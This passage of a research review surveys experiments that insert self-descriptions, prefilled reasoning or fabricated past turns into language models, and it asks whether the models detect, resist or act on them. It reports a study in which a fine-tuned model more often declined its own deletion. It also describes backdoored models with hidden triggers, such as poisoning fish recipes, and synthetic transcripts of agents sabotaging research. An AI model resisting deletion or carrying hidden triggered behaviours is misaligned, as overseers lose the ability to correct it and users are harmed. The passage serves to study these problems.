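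Because of the filter, the researchers know in advance what the model would normally answer, so they can recognize a return to its usual behaviour. The filter also limits the study to preferences strong enough to survive rewording. Since it left a different set of questions for each model, the models' scores are not directly comparable. One figure caption mentions nine models, but the text, sample sizes and regressions cover eight.

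In the basic version of the experiment, the researchers had the tested model write the inserted text in a separate conversation, telling it which option to argue for. The text was either same-direction, supporting the option the model already preferred, or opposite-direction, supporting the other one. The researchers then inserted the text in each of the three forms and let the model continue.

They counted resistance when the model's final position disagreed with the inserted text, including when it hedged. To measure detection, they then asked the model whether any of its earlier content was the product of tampering. It had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. The score is

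$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{"not me"} \mid \text{inserted}) + P(\text{"me"} \mid \text{genuine})\big],$$

so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

With opposite-direction reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It never disowned its own text, which means it identified only about a third of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them. In the rest, it followed the inserted text to an answer it had previously rejected all seven times. So text in the assistant's turn can change what a model says it prefers. The study did not put the same arguments in a user's message, so it can't show how much of that change depends on the text appearing to be the model's own.

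### Detection and resistance are different things

The results for Opus 4.5 don't fit well with the idea that a model departs from inserted text because it detects that the text isn't its own. The table covers opposite-direction text.

| Form of insertion | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Prefilled opening | 35% | 28% | 12% |
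| Fabricated past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In the remaining trials, Opus 4.5 either both detected and resisted the text or did neither. After a prefilled opening, it usually followed the text even when it later answered "not me", probably because it was in the middle of a sentence arguing for one side. After a fabricated past turn, it rarely detected anything but often changed its answer. Across all models, forms and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was 0.08.

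The other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of opposite-direction reasoning and 66% of openings, but it also raised a few false alarms on its own text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever detected anything, but they sometimes resisted anyway.

Wang and colleagues had another model classify 596 continuations in which Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted text. Only 27% explicitly corrected that text, so a researcher who looked only for objections would miss most of the resistance. In 63% of the continuations, Opus 4.5 changed direction with a word such as "actually" or "honestly", and in 40% it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the earlier one. (A continuation could have more than one label.) In one case, the inserted text praised color-coded folders and stopped partway through the claim that color engages the brain in a way that text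 labels simply cannot match. Opus 4.5 supplied the last two words, "cannot match", and then recommended text labels.

### Which cues matter

To find out what drives each response, Wang and colleagues varied the direction of the inserted text and its style separately. For style, they had four other models rewrite the text in their own words without changing its position.

The study reports the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio of 2 means a condition doubles them. Text arguing against a model's preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 6.5 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 32.4 in Opus 4.5, and somewhere in between in the other six models. Part of this increase comes from how the study defines resistance. When the text argues for what the model already prefers, the model can only "resist" by giving up its own preference, which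 it would seldom do even if it ignored the text. The ratios therefore show that stable preferences often survive, but not that models react against text they disagree with.

Direction had less effect on detection. In the four models that detected insertions, the odds ratios ranged from 1.7 to 3.7, and the result for Haiku 4.5 was inconclusive. Style had a much larger effect in the Claude models, where another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Opus 4.5, 5.7 in Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 in Haiku 4.5. It made no difference in Gemini 3 Flash. Once the analysis accounted for direction, style had essentially no effect on resistance overall. For Opus 4.5, a regression with clustered standard errors showed a small increase in resistance, but the mixed-effects model did not.

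The researchers also let Opus 4.5 reason before giving its verdict and sorted the reasons behind 2,322 detections. In 97% of the detections of prefilled reasoning, it mentioned an odd structure, nearly always the visible thinking tag. Opus 4.5 rarely writes that tag when answering casual questions, so the 67.6% may partly measure how well it detects the workaround for closed models. In the detections of prefilled openings, it cited a voice that didn't sound right 77% of the time and claims to experiences or tastes it doesn't have 57% of the time.

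For fabricated past turns, 69% cited the voice and 50% cited a contradiction between the earlier turn and the later answer. That contradiction exists only because the model changed its answer, so in some cases the model may have detected the tampering because it resisted, rather than resisted because it detected the tampering. The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the concern would remain without them because the question about tampering always came last.

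These cues would confound the bookkeeping experiment. "I am a careless assistant" sounds less like a Claude model than "I am a careful assistant" does, so the model would probably recognize the careless statement as inserted more often. The two conditions in the main comparison would then differ in how often the model detects the insertion, as well as in meaning.

### Warnings, reasoning and imitation

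Detection rates depend heavily on how a researcher asks. For opposite-direction reasoning, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy in this test rose from 72% with the standard question to 86% when the question explained how prefilling works and what signs to look for. It reached 96% when the model could reason before answering. For past turns, either change raised accuracy from near chance to about 70%. A question that did not mention tampering lowered accuracy in every condition. A model that answers "me" to the standard question may therefore still have detected the insertion.

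A warning at the start of the conversation had a larger effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues told Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that some assistant content might be inserted, and that it should refuse to be steered by text that wasn't its own. Resistance to opposite-direction text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, and detection rose by 24 to 28 points. The warning also made the model depart more often from its own earlier answers when nobody had altered them, with the rate rising from 1% to 12%.

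Detection fell when the researchers gave the model writing the inserted text five of its own ordinary answers to copy. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for past turns. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning. Resistance also fell, but by less. Writing inserted self-descriptions in the model's own style is therefore an easy precaution against detection.

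Gemma 3 27B, one of the models with low detection rates, could still detect insertions in some exaggerated styles. It detected 1% of insertions when the researchers rewrote the text in capitals with many exclamation marks, but 96% when they used a cutesy internet dialect full of stuttering and "uwu". Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected less than 8% even in that dialect.

The strength of a preference affected how well Opus 4.5 resisted inserted text that opposed its preference, but not how well it detected that text. When the researchers brought back questions on which the model had been less consistent, it gave way much more easily.

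The study comes closest to testing self-description in a set of 331 high-stakes questions. Some asked whether the model would say a given statement about itself, such as "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me", and the rest were moral judgments. Inserted reasoning pushed the model towards the answer it normally rejected. Resistance in Opus 4.5 rose from 48.7% on the trivial questions to 86.8%, while balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, barely above chance. Essentially none of the continuations attributed the inserted text to someone else. Opus 4.5 called the question loaded or described the inserted answer as its own mistake, as in "My first response was overthinking it".

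This suggests that the model would strongly resist an inserted claim to bad character whether or not it recognized the insertion. But the results combine the statements about the self with the moral questions, and the outcome measured was again the model's answer to the same question. Nobody checked whether a model that had apparently claimed to seek power then behaved differently on another task.

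### Longer conversations

Real transcripts contain many more cues than a question about tea. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, cut them off partway and had each model write the next step. When they then asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier turns, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so they could not measure a false-positive rate or rule out that the model would also disown its own misconduct.

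Harmless transcripts allowed a fairer test because the researchers could include each model's own work. When the researchers asked plainly who wrote the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding tasks and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding and 74% on chats. If these models had a general ability to recognize their own writing, it should have carried over from one setting to the other.

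Some of the cues were unrelated to writing, such as whether the work had succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim successful coding transcripts as their own. In one case, Gemini claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied producing almost every transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

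Another cue came from a software fault in Inspect, the program that ran the evaluations, which added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of insertion. Leaving them in changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. Anyone who fabricates a past turn should therefore check the raw request, because a stray marker in one condition could produce a difference that the statement did not cause.

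In a final test, 14 models saw the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left unchanged or replaced, usually with another model's text. The models rated how likely the turn was to have come from a different source. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replaced turn higher than a random original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

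When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned it. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced an assistant turn with an unrelated passage about a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance that the passage had been inserted at 100 out of 100, but when it continued the conversation, it ignored the passage and didn't mention tampering.

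In a subtler example that is more relevant to self-descriptions, the researchers replaced one turn in a casual conversation about local crime with a formal, bulleted answer from GPT-4o-mini. Sonnet 4 rated the chance that this turn had been inserted at 85 out of 100, largely because of its formal style. Yet when Sonnet 4 continued the conversation in a separate run, it wrote in the same style. A model can therefore identify inserted text and still be influenced by it.

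### Reading a null result

A model in the bookkeeping experiment might flag the same share of wrong totals after "I am careful" as after "I am careless". This could happen because such statements don't influence the model at all, because the model detected that it hadn't written the statement and discounted it, or because a stable habit of checking totals outweighed the statement's influence.

Several related results make it plausible that a general trait statement doesn't change what a model does. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation. The models' stated intentions about a specific behaviour correlated with what they did. For sycophancy, or giving in to social pressure, the correlation was 0.47, and it disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.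 Broad personality items, such as seeing oneself as cautious, predicted almost nothing even within one conversation. "I am careful" is much more like these broad items than like a stated intention about a specific behaviour. But the models chose their own answers, and the questionnaire may have acted as a mild instruction, so these correlations don't show what an inserted answer would do.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, directly changed the internal activity of four small models instead of inserting text. They derived the changes from descriptions of risk-takers and of broad personality profiles. The changes shifted the models' answers about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted their actual risk-taking in none. This is the pattern one would expect if self-descriptions were a surface narrative.

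Evidence also suggests that training a self-conception into a model can change its behaviour. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned five models on statements about what they are, such as being identical to their parameters. The training data contained no preferences or actions, yet the models' later choices moved in the predicted direction in 72 of 75 comparisons. For example, a model trained to identify with its parameters declined more often when a maintainer proposed deleting them. So if inserting "I am careful" into a conversation has no effect, the reason may be that a single sentence is too weak, rather than that self-descriptions and behaviour are unconnected.

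To test whether recognition explains a null result, researchers can randomly vary how recognizable the statement is and see whether its effect on the receipts changes. This is better than dropping the trials in which the model answers "not me", because that answer comes after the behaviour and may depend on it. Wang and colleagues varied recognizability by rewriting the text in another model's style. Detection in the Claude models rose sharply, but resistance hardly changed, which is fairly good evidence that recognizing a foreign style explains little of the resistance to inserted preferences. The warning raised both detection and resistance, but it also told the model to resist, so the increase in resistance can't be attributed to recognition alone.

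A stable habit is easier to check for. The researcher can run each receipt several times without the statement and record how often the model flags it. If the statement affects receipts flagged about half the time but not those flagged nearly always, the habit probably outweighed the statement. The comparison should use log-odds, because the same change in log-odds moves a rate of 50% by many more percentage points than a rate of 98%. If the statement has no effect even on receipts flagged about half the time, and even when it closely matches the model's own style, the most likely explanation is that the statement is too weak to change what the model does.

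Stable habits may well be a bigger obstacle in newer models. In the transcripts of misconduct, Claude 3 Haiku avoided continuing the bad behaviour about 58% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 94%. Release date predicted this better than model size did. Wang and colleagues note that better recognition of prefills or of evaluations could also explain the trend. The newest models they tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These checks would be even more necessary for a null result on one of the more capable models released since.

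## Experiments that give a model a written description of itself

A page of description might change a model's habits even if one inserted sentence is too weak to do so. Researchers usually put the description in the system prompt instead of the assistant's turn. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, Babu and colleagues gave one model's account of itself to a second model and measured whether the second model then made the same choices as the first. They call this a quine test, after the name for a computer program that prints its own source code.

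### How the Quine Test works

Babu and colleagues started with 200 questions, each offering two short options, and kept 110 after screening them on six models. They dropped questions on which a model's usual choice tended to change when they swapped the order of the options. One of the remaining questions offers "A memorable rounded figure for the headline" or "The exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". Others concern foreign aid, AI governance or the model itself. The researchers normally asked each question four times, twice in each order, to estimate how often a model picks each option.

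For one pair of models, the test runs as follows:

1. The author, the model whose choices the test tries to reproduce, answers all the questions under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
2. In a separate conversation with no system prompt, the author writes a description of its values, preferences, personality and way of deciding.
3. Another model, the receiver, answers the questions under the generic prompt.
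4. The receiver answers them again with the author's description as its system prompt.
5. A fresh copy of the author also answers them with that description as its system prompt.

The text from step 2 is a native self-description, meaning one that a model writes under ordinary prompting with no assigned persona.

The researchers compare two sets of answers with a fidelity score. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of the time the author picks the first option, and let $q_i$ be the same share for the model under comparison. Over $n$ questions,

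$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h\!\left(\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_i)+h(q_i)}{2}\right],$$

where $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$. The bracket is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when the models always choose opposite options. If the author always picks the first option and the other model picks it half the time, the divergence is 0.31.

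Fidelity is therefore not the percentage of matching answers, and most scores fall near the top of the scale. Because sampling is random, even a fresh copy of a model averaged only 0.979 against its own earlier answers. Two different models scored about 0.89 before either had read a description, so a perfect description could raise their score by only about 0.09.

Let $B$ be the receiver's fidelity to the author under the generic prompt and $F_{\text{cross}}$ its fidelity with the description. The transfer gain is

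$$T = F_{\text{cross}} - B.$$

A 500-word description that DeepSeek V3 wrote of itself made GLM-4.5-Air choose less like DeepSeek V3. The gain was $0.831 - 0.886 = -0.055$, with a 95% interval from −0.099 to −0.015.

A fresh copy of DeepSeek scored 0.929 with the same description. DeepSeek had matched itself at 0.985 under the generic prompt, so the description lowered its score by 0.056, almost exactly as much as it lowered GLM's. DeepSeek's higher score is therefore not evidence that it made better use of its own description than GLM did.

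### Which texts carried preferences over

Babu and colleagues ran the test on ten models from nine laboratories. They arranged the models in three groups of three plus one extra pair, which gave 20 combinations of author and receiver. The table shows average fidelity for several kinds of text. The researchers calculated the gains before rounding.

| Text in the receiver's system prompt | Generic prompt | With the text | Gain |
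|---|---|---|---|
| The author's native self-description, 500 words | 0.892 | 0.875 | −0.018 |
| Unrelated prose, 500 words | 0.892 | 0.883 | −0.010 |
| A list of the author's answers to all 110 questions | 0.863 | 0.960 | +0.097 |
| A policy that the researchers had assigned to the author | 0.68 | 0.87 | +0.198 |
| The author's self-description, written under that policy | 0.68 | 0.86 | +0.185 |

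The last three rows come from one group of three models. In the two policy rows, the target is the author's choices while following the policy, and the scores cover 57 of the questions.

Native self-descriptions gave no average gain at any length, from 84 words to 2,471. Authors wrote no better descriptions when they knew their text would run another system. It also didn't help to add an instruction to answer exactly as the described entity would (the average change was −0.013). For every kind of native self-description in the system prompt, the data rule out an average gain of 0.01 or more at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to these ten models and these texts, because the calculation allowed only the questions to vary.

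At least one pair differed from the average. Grok 4.3's description moved DeepSeek V3 towards Grok by 0.065. A single positive result among 20 pairs could be chance, but the same pair also gained 0.073 with a paraphrase and 0.071 with a longer description. DeepSeek V3 was the receiver in every significant gain from a native self-description, so it may respond to such texts differently from the other models.

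Receivers given the answer list reached a fidelity of 0.955 to 0.960 in all three groups, which shows that a prompt can change these choices a great deal. They only had to look up the answers, though, so this did not test whether they could infer an author's preferences from examples. Lists of answers to *other* questions at first seemed to push receivers away from the author, but these lists had two flaws. Each line put the chosen option first, and receivers picked up the pattern, choosing the first option 62.7% of the time instead of 49.5%. The lists also used questions dropped in the screening, on which a model's usual choice was unstable. Shuffling the options while keeping such questions changed the gain only from −0.061 to −0.043. When the researchers also switched to questions with stable answers, the gain was −0.008, with an interval that included small effects in either direction.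 They could not tell how much each flaw had contributed.

The assigned policies are more informative, because here a description in ordinary prose did raise fidelity. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words each. "Guardian" was cautious and deferred to human oversight, "pioneer" valued autonomy and risk, and "ledger" maximized total welfare. None mentioned a test question. A model following one of these policies wrote a description of itself, and another model read only that description. The second model's fidelity rose by 0.185, nearly as much as when it read the policy itself. On the same questions, native descriptions lowered fidelity by 0.010.

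So the receivers could act on a first-person account of someone's outlook. The comparison doesn't explain why native accounts failed. An author with a policy in its prompt had a specification to copy from, and may have repeated some of its wording. Its description also had far more room to help, because the policies had moved the authors a long way from how other models normally choose.

### Influence without reproduction

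Native self-descriptions changed behaviour. When models read their own 500-word descriptions, their average fidelity to their usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Grok 4.3's fidelity fell to 0.843. Some of the average loss came from removing the generic prompt, which the description replaced. Removing that prompt without adding anything lowered fidelity to 0.960.

Unrelated prose is the better comparison because, like a self-description, it replaces the generic prompt and fills the same space. Average fidelity was 0.943 with 500 words about everyday scenes and 0.954 with 500 words about ocean currents. A model's own description lowered fidelity modestly more than unrelated text did. The difference was clearest against the text about ocean currents, weaker against the scenes, and absent at 100 words. Another model's description had about the same effect as the model's own, at 0.926. Unlike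 the unrelated prose, however, self-descriptions are written in the first person and often contain directions, so the extra drop in fidelity may not come from claims about identity.

Babu and colleagues measured where receivers moved by comparing each change with the gap between receiver and author. On an average question, the description changed the probability of a choice by 0.119, prose changed it by 0.094, and repeating the question unchanged gave a difference of 0.044. Receivers moved 18% of the way towards the author with a description and 11% with prose. The prose contains no information about the author, so most of this apparent movement towards the author needs another explanation. One possibility is that any distraction makes extreme choices more moderate.

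It may seem odd that receivers could move towards the author by 18% of the gap and still end up further away. The explanation is that the rest of the movement went in other directions. If the original gap has length 1, the average figures imply a total movement of about 0.9, made up of 0.18 along the line to the author and about 0.88 at right angles to it. The remaining distance is then

$$\sqrt{(1-0.18)^2 + 0.88^2} \approx 1.2,$$

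or about 20% more than at the start. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but the distance did increase in 15 of the 20 pairs.

The sideways movement depended much more on which model read the description than on which model it described. A receiver's changes under different authors' descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with one another, but only 0.29 with its change under prose. Receivers moved more towards the description's true author than towards the third model in their group in 46 of 96 cases, where guessing would give 48.

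Here, self-descriptions clearly changed receivers' choices but had no measured effect on how closely receivers resembled the author. These results don't show whether receivers behaved as the text described. If an author describes itself inaccurately, a receiver that follows the description perfectly will still score badly on resemblance to the author.

Gemma 4 31B visibly followed its own description. The description, which it wrote for another system to use, included directions to say that it has no preferences. With that text as its own system prompt, Gemma gave a usable answer in only 163 of 440 attempts (four per question). This large change in conduct closely matches the description, but the fidelity score doesn't reflect it because the score counts only usable answers.

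### Why native descriptions may carry so little

A native self-description can help a receiver imitate its author only if it contains information specific to that author. Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models predict their own behaviour poorly, also compared how well each model's predictions about itself fitted that model and the other models. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for the model that made the predictions.

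The average of other models' predictions about themselves tracked a given model's behaviour at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the model's own predictions. Averaging removes noise, which gives the group an unfair advantage, so the 0.02 is stronger evidence. In a further comparison, where both sides had the same record of a model's behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 as an outside analyst and the models themselves reached 0.19.

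This could mean that assistants behave so much alike that a model has little to know about itself in particular. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to a model. The share was only about 4% for tests of general knowledge, so a failure there is unsurprising, but it was about 97% for tests of whether an agent follows its employer's policies. On the two evaluations of that second kind, direct self-reports still had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08 with behaviour. The newest models in the study did no better than the smaller ones.

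The one consistent effect of the word "you" was that models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. A native self-description is likely to combine what a model has learned about assistants with some self-flattery.

That would explain much of the Quine Test's results. A receiver given a generic account of a good assistant learns nothing about how Grok differs from DeepSeek, and it may overdo the virtues that all the descriptions share. This link is an inference, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of specific behaviours, not essays. If it is right, sentences taken from a model's own samples will be inconspicuous in an insertion experiment, but most will be too similar to one another to produce a strong contrast.

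### From the system prompt to the assistant's turn

Babu and colleagues never placed a description in an assistant message, so their results can't be assumed to apply to prefills or fabricated past turns. The system prompt holds the developer's instructions, so "I favour caution" may work there as an instruction for how to behave in the conversation, even though it is worded as a self-description. The researchers' policies also ended with a direct instruction to choose whichever option fits the outlook, and a description written under such a policy could have some of the same effect as that instruction.

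They tested one other position, the user's message. The average gain there was −0.005 with the description and +0.098 with the answer list, both close to the results from the system prompt. This suggests that the position matters little as long as someone other than the model appears to supply the text.

When the self-description is placed in the assistant's turn, the model appears to have already made the claim. This could strengthen the effect, since a careless act would contradict the conversation so far. It could also weaken the effect, because models often resist inserted text that opposes their usual preferences, as seen in the experiments on inserted preferences.

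The outcome Babu and colleagues measured is another reason for caution. The model chose between two hypothetical options by answering with one letter, and had no task to carry out. The guardian policy mentions deference to expert consensus, and some of the questions are about how to form beliefs, so the policy is directly relevant to those answers. The sentence "I am careful" is less directly related to how a model handles a wrong total on a receipt.

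Even so, the policy-based descriptions resemble an inserted "I am careless" more closely than the native ones do, because they too give the model an outlook that differs from its usual one. They provide fairly strong evidence that a detailed first-person description written by another model can redirect a model's choices when it is used as a system prompt.

### Separating a persona from its wording

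Any new sentence in a prompt can change the output a little, so researchers need to know how much change to expect from the wording alone. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) addressed this problem by giving seven models instructions of the form "You are a" followed by one of 162 personas, such as an engineer, an atheist or a named politician. For comparison, they used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4, and also ran every model without a persona.

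The models always output their most probable next token, so the results did not depend on random sampling. Because the 30 control personas mean nearly the same thing, differences in a model's results across them show how sensitive it is to phrasing.

Results with the control personas mostly stayed close to those without a persona, while results with the 162 real personas varied more in every model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart. GPT-4 varied much less, with an average gap of 4.58 points over three datasets. Comparing the gaps between best and worst exaggerates the contrast with the controls, because 162 personas will produce more extreme scores than 30 even if the underlying spread is the same. Variance is a fairer comparison, and the researchers found that it was greater among the real personas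 for all seven attitudes they measured.

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested whether persona wording affected answers to attitude questionnaires, for seven attitudes in seven models. The 162 personas had a statistically significant effect in 44 of those 49 combinations, but the controls, which were paraphrases of "helpful assistant", also had one in 35. A researcher who found that "I am careful" significantly changed a model's answers would therefore have learned very little, unless the change was larger than the difference in answers between "I am careful" and other sentences that mean the same.

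Refusals varied even more erratically. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person", a far larger gap than the difference in meaning between the terms could justify. Refusal rates also varied among paraphrases of "helpful assistant". An experiment that compares refusals after one careful and one careless sentence could easily pick up this kind of difference.

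Paraphrases can also help rule out a false negative. To test whether poor wording explained the failure of native descriptions in the Quine Test, Babu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword them without changing their claims. The reworded descriptions produced a gain of −0.007, compared with −0.004 for the originals in the same pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote descriptions over five rounds, guided by the questions on which the receiver still disagreed with the model that wrote the description. In five of the six pairs, no rewrite beat the original, even on the questions used for guidance. Poor wording is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failure.

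### Do changed self-reports come with changed conduct?

A prompt that changes how a model describes itself may not change the rest of its behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* with 12 models trained to follow instructions. They wrote persona prompts using words associated with a trait, in three formats taken from earlier research. One persona was agreeable, and the other had strong self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals.

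The models then filled in two standard personality questionnaires and did a task. For the agreeable persona, the task measured sycophancy. A model answered a moral dilemma, then received the same dilemma preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to match the user's. For the self-regulated persona, the task was a card game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The researchers told the model that some of the 32 cards earned points and others lost them, and the model chose how many to turn over.

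The personas changed the questionnaires dramatically and the tasks hardly at all. To compare them, Han and colleagues asked how well a score reveals whether the model had the persona. For a standardized score $z$, their regression has the form

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{persona}) = \alpha + \beta z + \text{controls}.$$

For self-reported agreeableness, $\beta$ was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by $e^{3.95}$, or about 52. For sycophancy, $\beta$ was 0.03, so the same rise in the sycophancy score multiplies the odds by 1.03. Risk-taking didn't reliably predict whether the model had the self-regulated persona in any of the three formats.

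These coefficients measure how easily one can tell the two conditions apart, not how much the behaviour changed. A real but small change in sycophancy would produce a low $\beta$ if models also varied a lot for other reasons. The analysis also fits one coefficient to all 12 models, so an increase in some and a decrease in others would partly cancel. The sycophancy result wasn't uniformly null either, since $\beta$ ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three formats and the association was statistically significant in at least one.

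The strong result for self-reports is also less impressive than it looks, because the prompt is full of words for agreeableness and the model only has to repeat them when a questionnaire asks about agreeableness. For the prompt to change its answers to the dilemmas, the model would have to infer that an agreeable character gives way to a stranger on a moral question. People who score high on agreeableness may tend to do that, but a model could reasonably play an agreeable character who politely keeps their answer.

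With those qualifications, the study is good evidence that a prompt can greatly change a model's self-reports without changing its conduct to a similar degree. The study used no reasoning models, and its newest model dates from 2025. Model size may also matter. In a separate test without special personas, the researchers checked whether traits and behaviour were linked in the same direction as in people. The small and medium-sized models did no better than chance. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time, the only result clearly above chance.

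Other persona experiments do find changes in conduct. Luz de Araujo and Roth had their personas rate tweets for racism and offensiveness, then compared the ratings with each persona's answers on the attitude questionnaires. In every model except the weakest, the relation between attitudes and ratings was closer to that found in human annotators than would be expected by chance. For example, in most models, personas that considered hate speech more harmful also gave higher offensiveness ratings to tweets targeting Black people.

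This is evidence against a complete separation between what models report and what they do. However, the persona came first and could have shaped the attitudes and the ratings independently, so the correlation doesn't show that the reported attitudes influenced the ratings. Rating a tweet is also similar to answering another question about hate speech.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger case in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected requests in which real users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and prepared a second version of each that removed the role but kept the task and formatting rules. Eight models answered both versions.

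The roles raised the expert depth of the answers, as rated by a judge model, by 18 to 20 percentage points in the four Qwen models and by 8 to 11 in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Expert depth barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program checked whether the answers followed formatting rules, such as avoiding commas or starting with a title in a set form. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models.

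The fall in compliance is the more interesting result for the simulator idea that a description works by selecting a character. Nothing in "You are a cardiologist" mentions commas, so the role affected behaviour outside its literal content. Cardiologists are not known for ignoring instructions, so a likelier explanation is that the role introduced professional layout habits that conflicted with the rules. A description can therefore have side effects that are hard to predict from the character it describes.

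The studies' apparently conflicting results so far fit a simple rule that descriptions change conduct when they contain usable guidance for the task. A role such as cardiologist indicates what kind of answer to write, and the policies in the Quine Test specified which considerations to favour. "Agreeable" gives almost no guidance about a moral dilemma or a deck of cards. Even when a description contains such guidance, a claim of competence may not help much. On law questions, the legal personas in Luz de Araujo and Roth's study ranked fourth on average, behind the same models with no persona, which ranked second.

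"I am careful" is between the two kinds. It gives more guidance about a receipt than "agreeable" does about a moral dilemma, but much less than "I add up every column before I accept a total". The sentence about columns would probably have a stronger effect on how the model handles receipts, but it is also closer to an instruction.

### Prefilled openings that elicit a disclosure

Researchers also use prefills to get a model to describe behaviour it already has, which reverses the order in the experiments above. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, started with copies of Qwen3-14B that they or others had fine-tuned to behave oddly under narrow conditions. One replied in French whenever a rare string appeared in the request. Another put a poisonous ingredient into recipes for fish. When asked general questions about themselves,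 such models usually answer as an ordinary assistant would.

Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a reporting adapter (a small set of additional weights) for each model. The training material paired 37 general questions with openings for the model's reply. For a question about anything unusual in the model's responses, one opening was "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". None of the questions or openings mentioned a particular behaviour.

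An opening like this commits the model to confessing something even if it has no hidden behaviour, so the completion alone is poor evidence that the behaviour exists. In this study, the openings alone were also not enough to produce correct reports. During training, the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern it showed on its fine-tuning data. When they removed that part of the training, or pushed in a random direction instead, the correct reports disappeared.

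They then asked each model 100 questions, with five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one answer described the real behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method that trains one adapter for use on many models. These figures include a control model with no hidden behaviour, for which a hit meant describing its mild tendency to give thorough answers. Under the new method, 29% of all answers confidently described a behaviour the model did not have, down from 59% under the earlier one, so a single confession is still unreliable.

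In this design, the report could not have caused the behaviour, because fine-tuning had created the behaviour before anyone asked for the report. The researchers checked this order by testing the model that switched to French at five stages of its training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the trigger had little or no effect, and above 0.50 once the trigger worked reliably. This suggests that the report followed the behaviour, though it is only one behaviour in one training run.

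Describing a behaviour and performing it turned out to have similar representations in the model. When Kutsyk and Zieliński strengthened the internal pattern for replying in French, the model could start to reply in French instead of saying that it sometimes does. To prevent this, they added a second constraint, which they built by comparing pairs of replies with the same content, one that mentioned a style in plain English and one written in that style. With this constraint, few of the unsuccessful answers performed the behaviour. But the experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a sentence about French in the conversation would have the same effect.

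This study did not measure whether a model behaved differently after making a report, which an insertion experiment must test. To adapt the bookkeeping task for this, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model to overlook wrong totals and leave another copy unchanged. Both copies would do the receipts with and without the same fabricated past turn, "One unusual thing about me is that I overlook wrong totals".

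If the fine-tuned copy overlooks as many totals on the receipts with the statement as without it, the statement merely describes an existing habit. If the unchanged copy begins to overlook totals when given the statement, the statement has caused the behaviour it describes. The researcher should write the full statement rather than let each copy complete the opening, because the two copies would write different statements, and any difference in their results on the receipts could come from the wording.

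## Experiments on whether it matters that the statement is the model's own

A description in a system prompt comes from someone else, even when it uses the first person. To test whether a statement has more influence when it appears to be the model's own, researchers have to compare it with the same statement credited to another speaker, which few have done. Two of the relevant experiments borrow their design from psychology, where researchers since the 1950s have studied what happens when people say or do things that don't reflect their views.

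### What psychologists found in people

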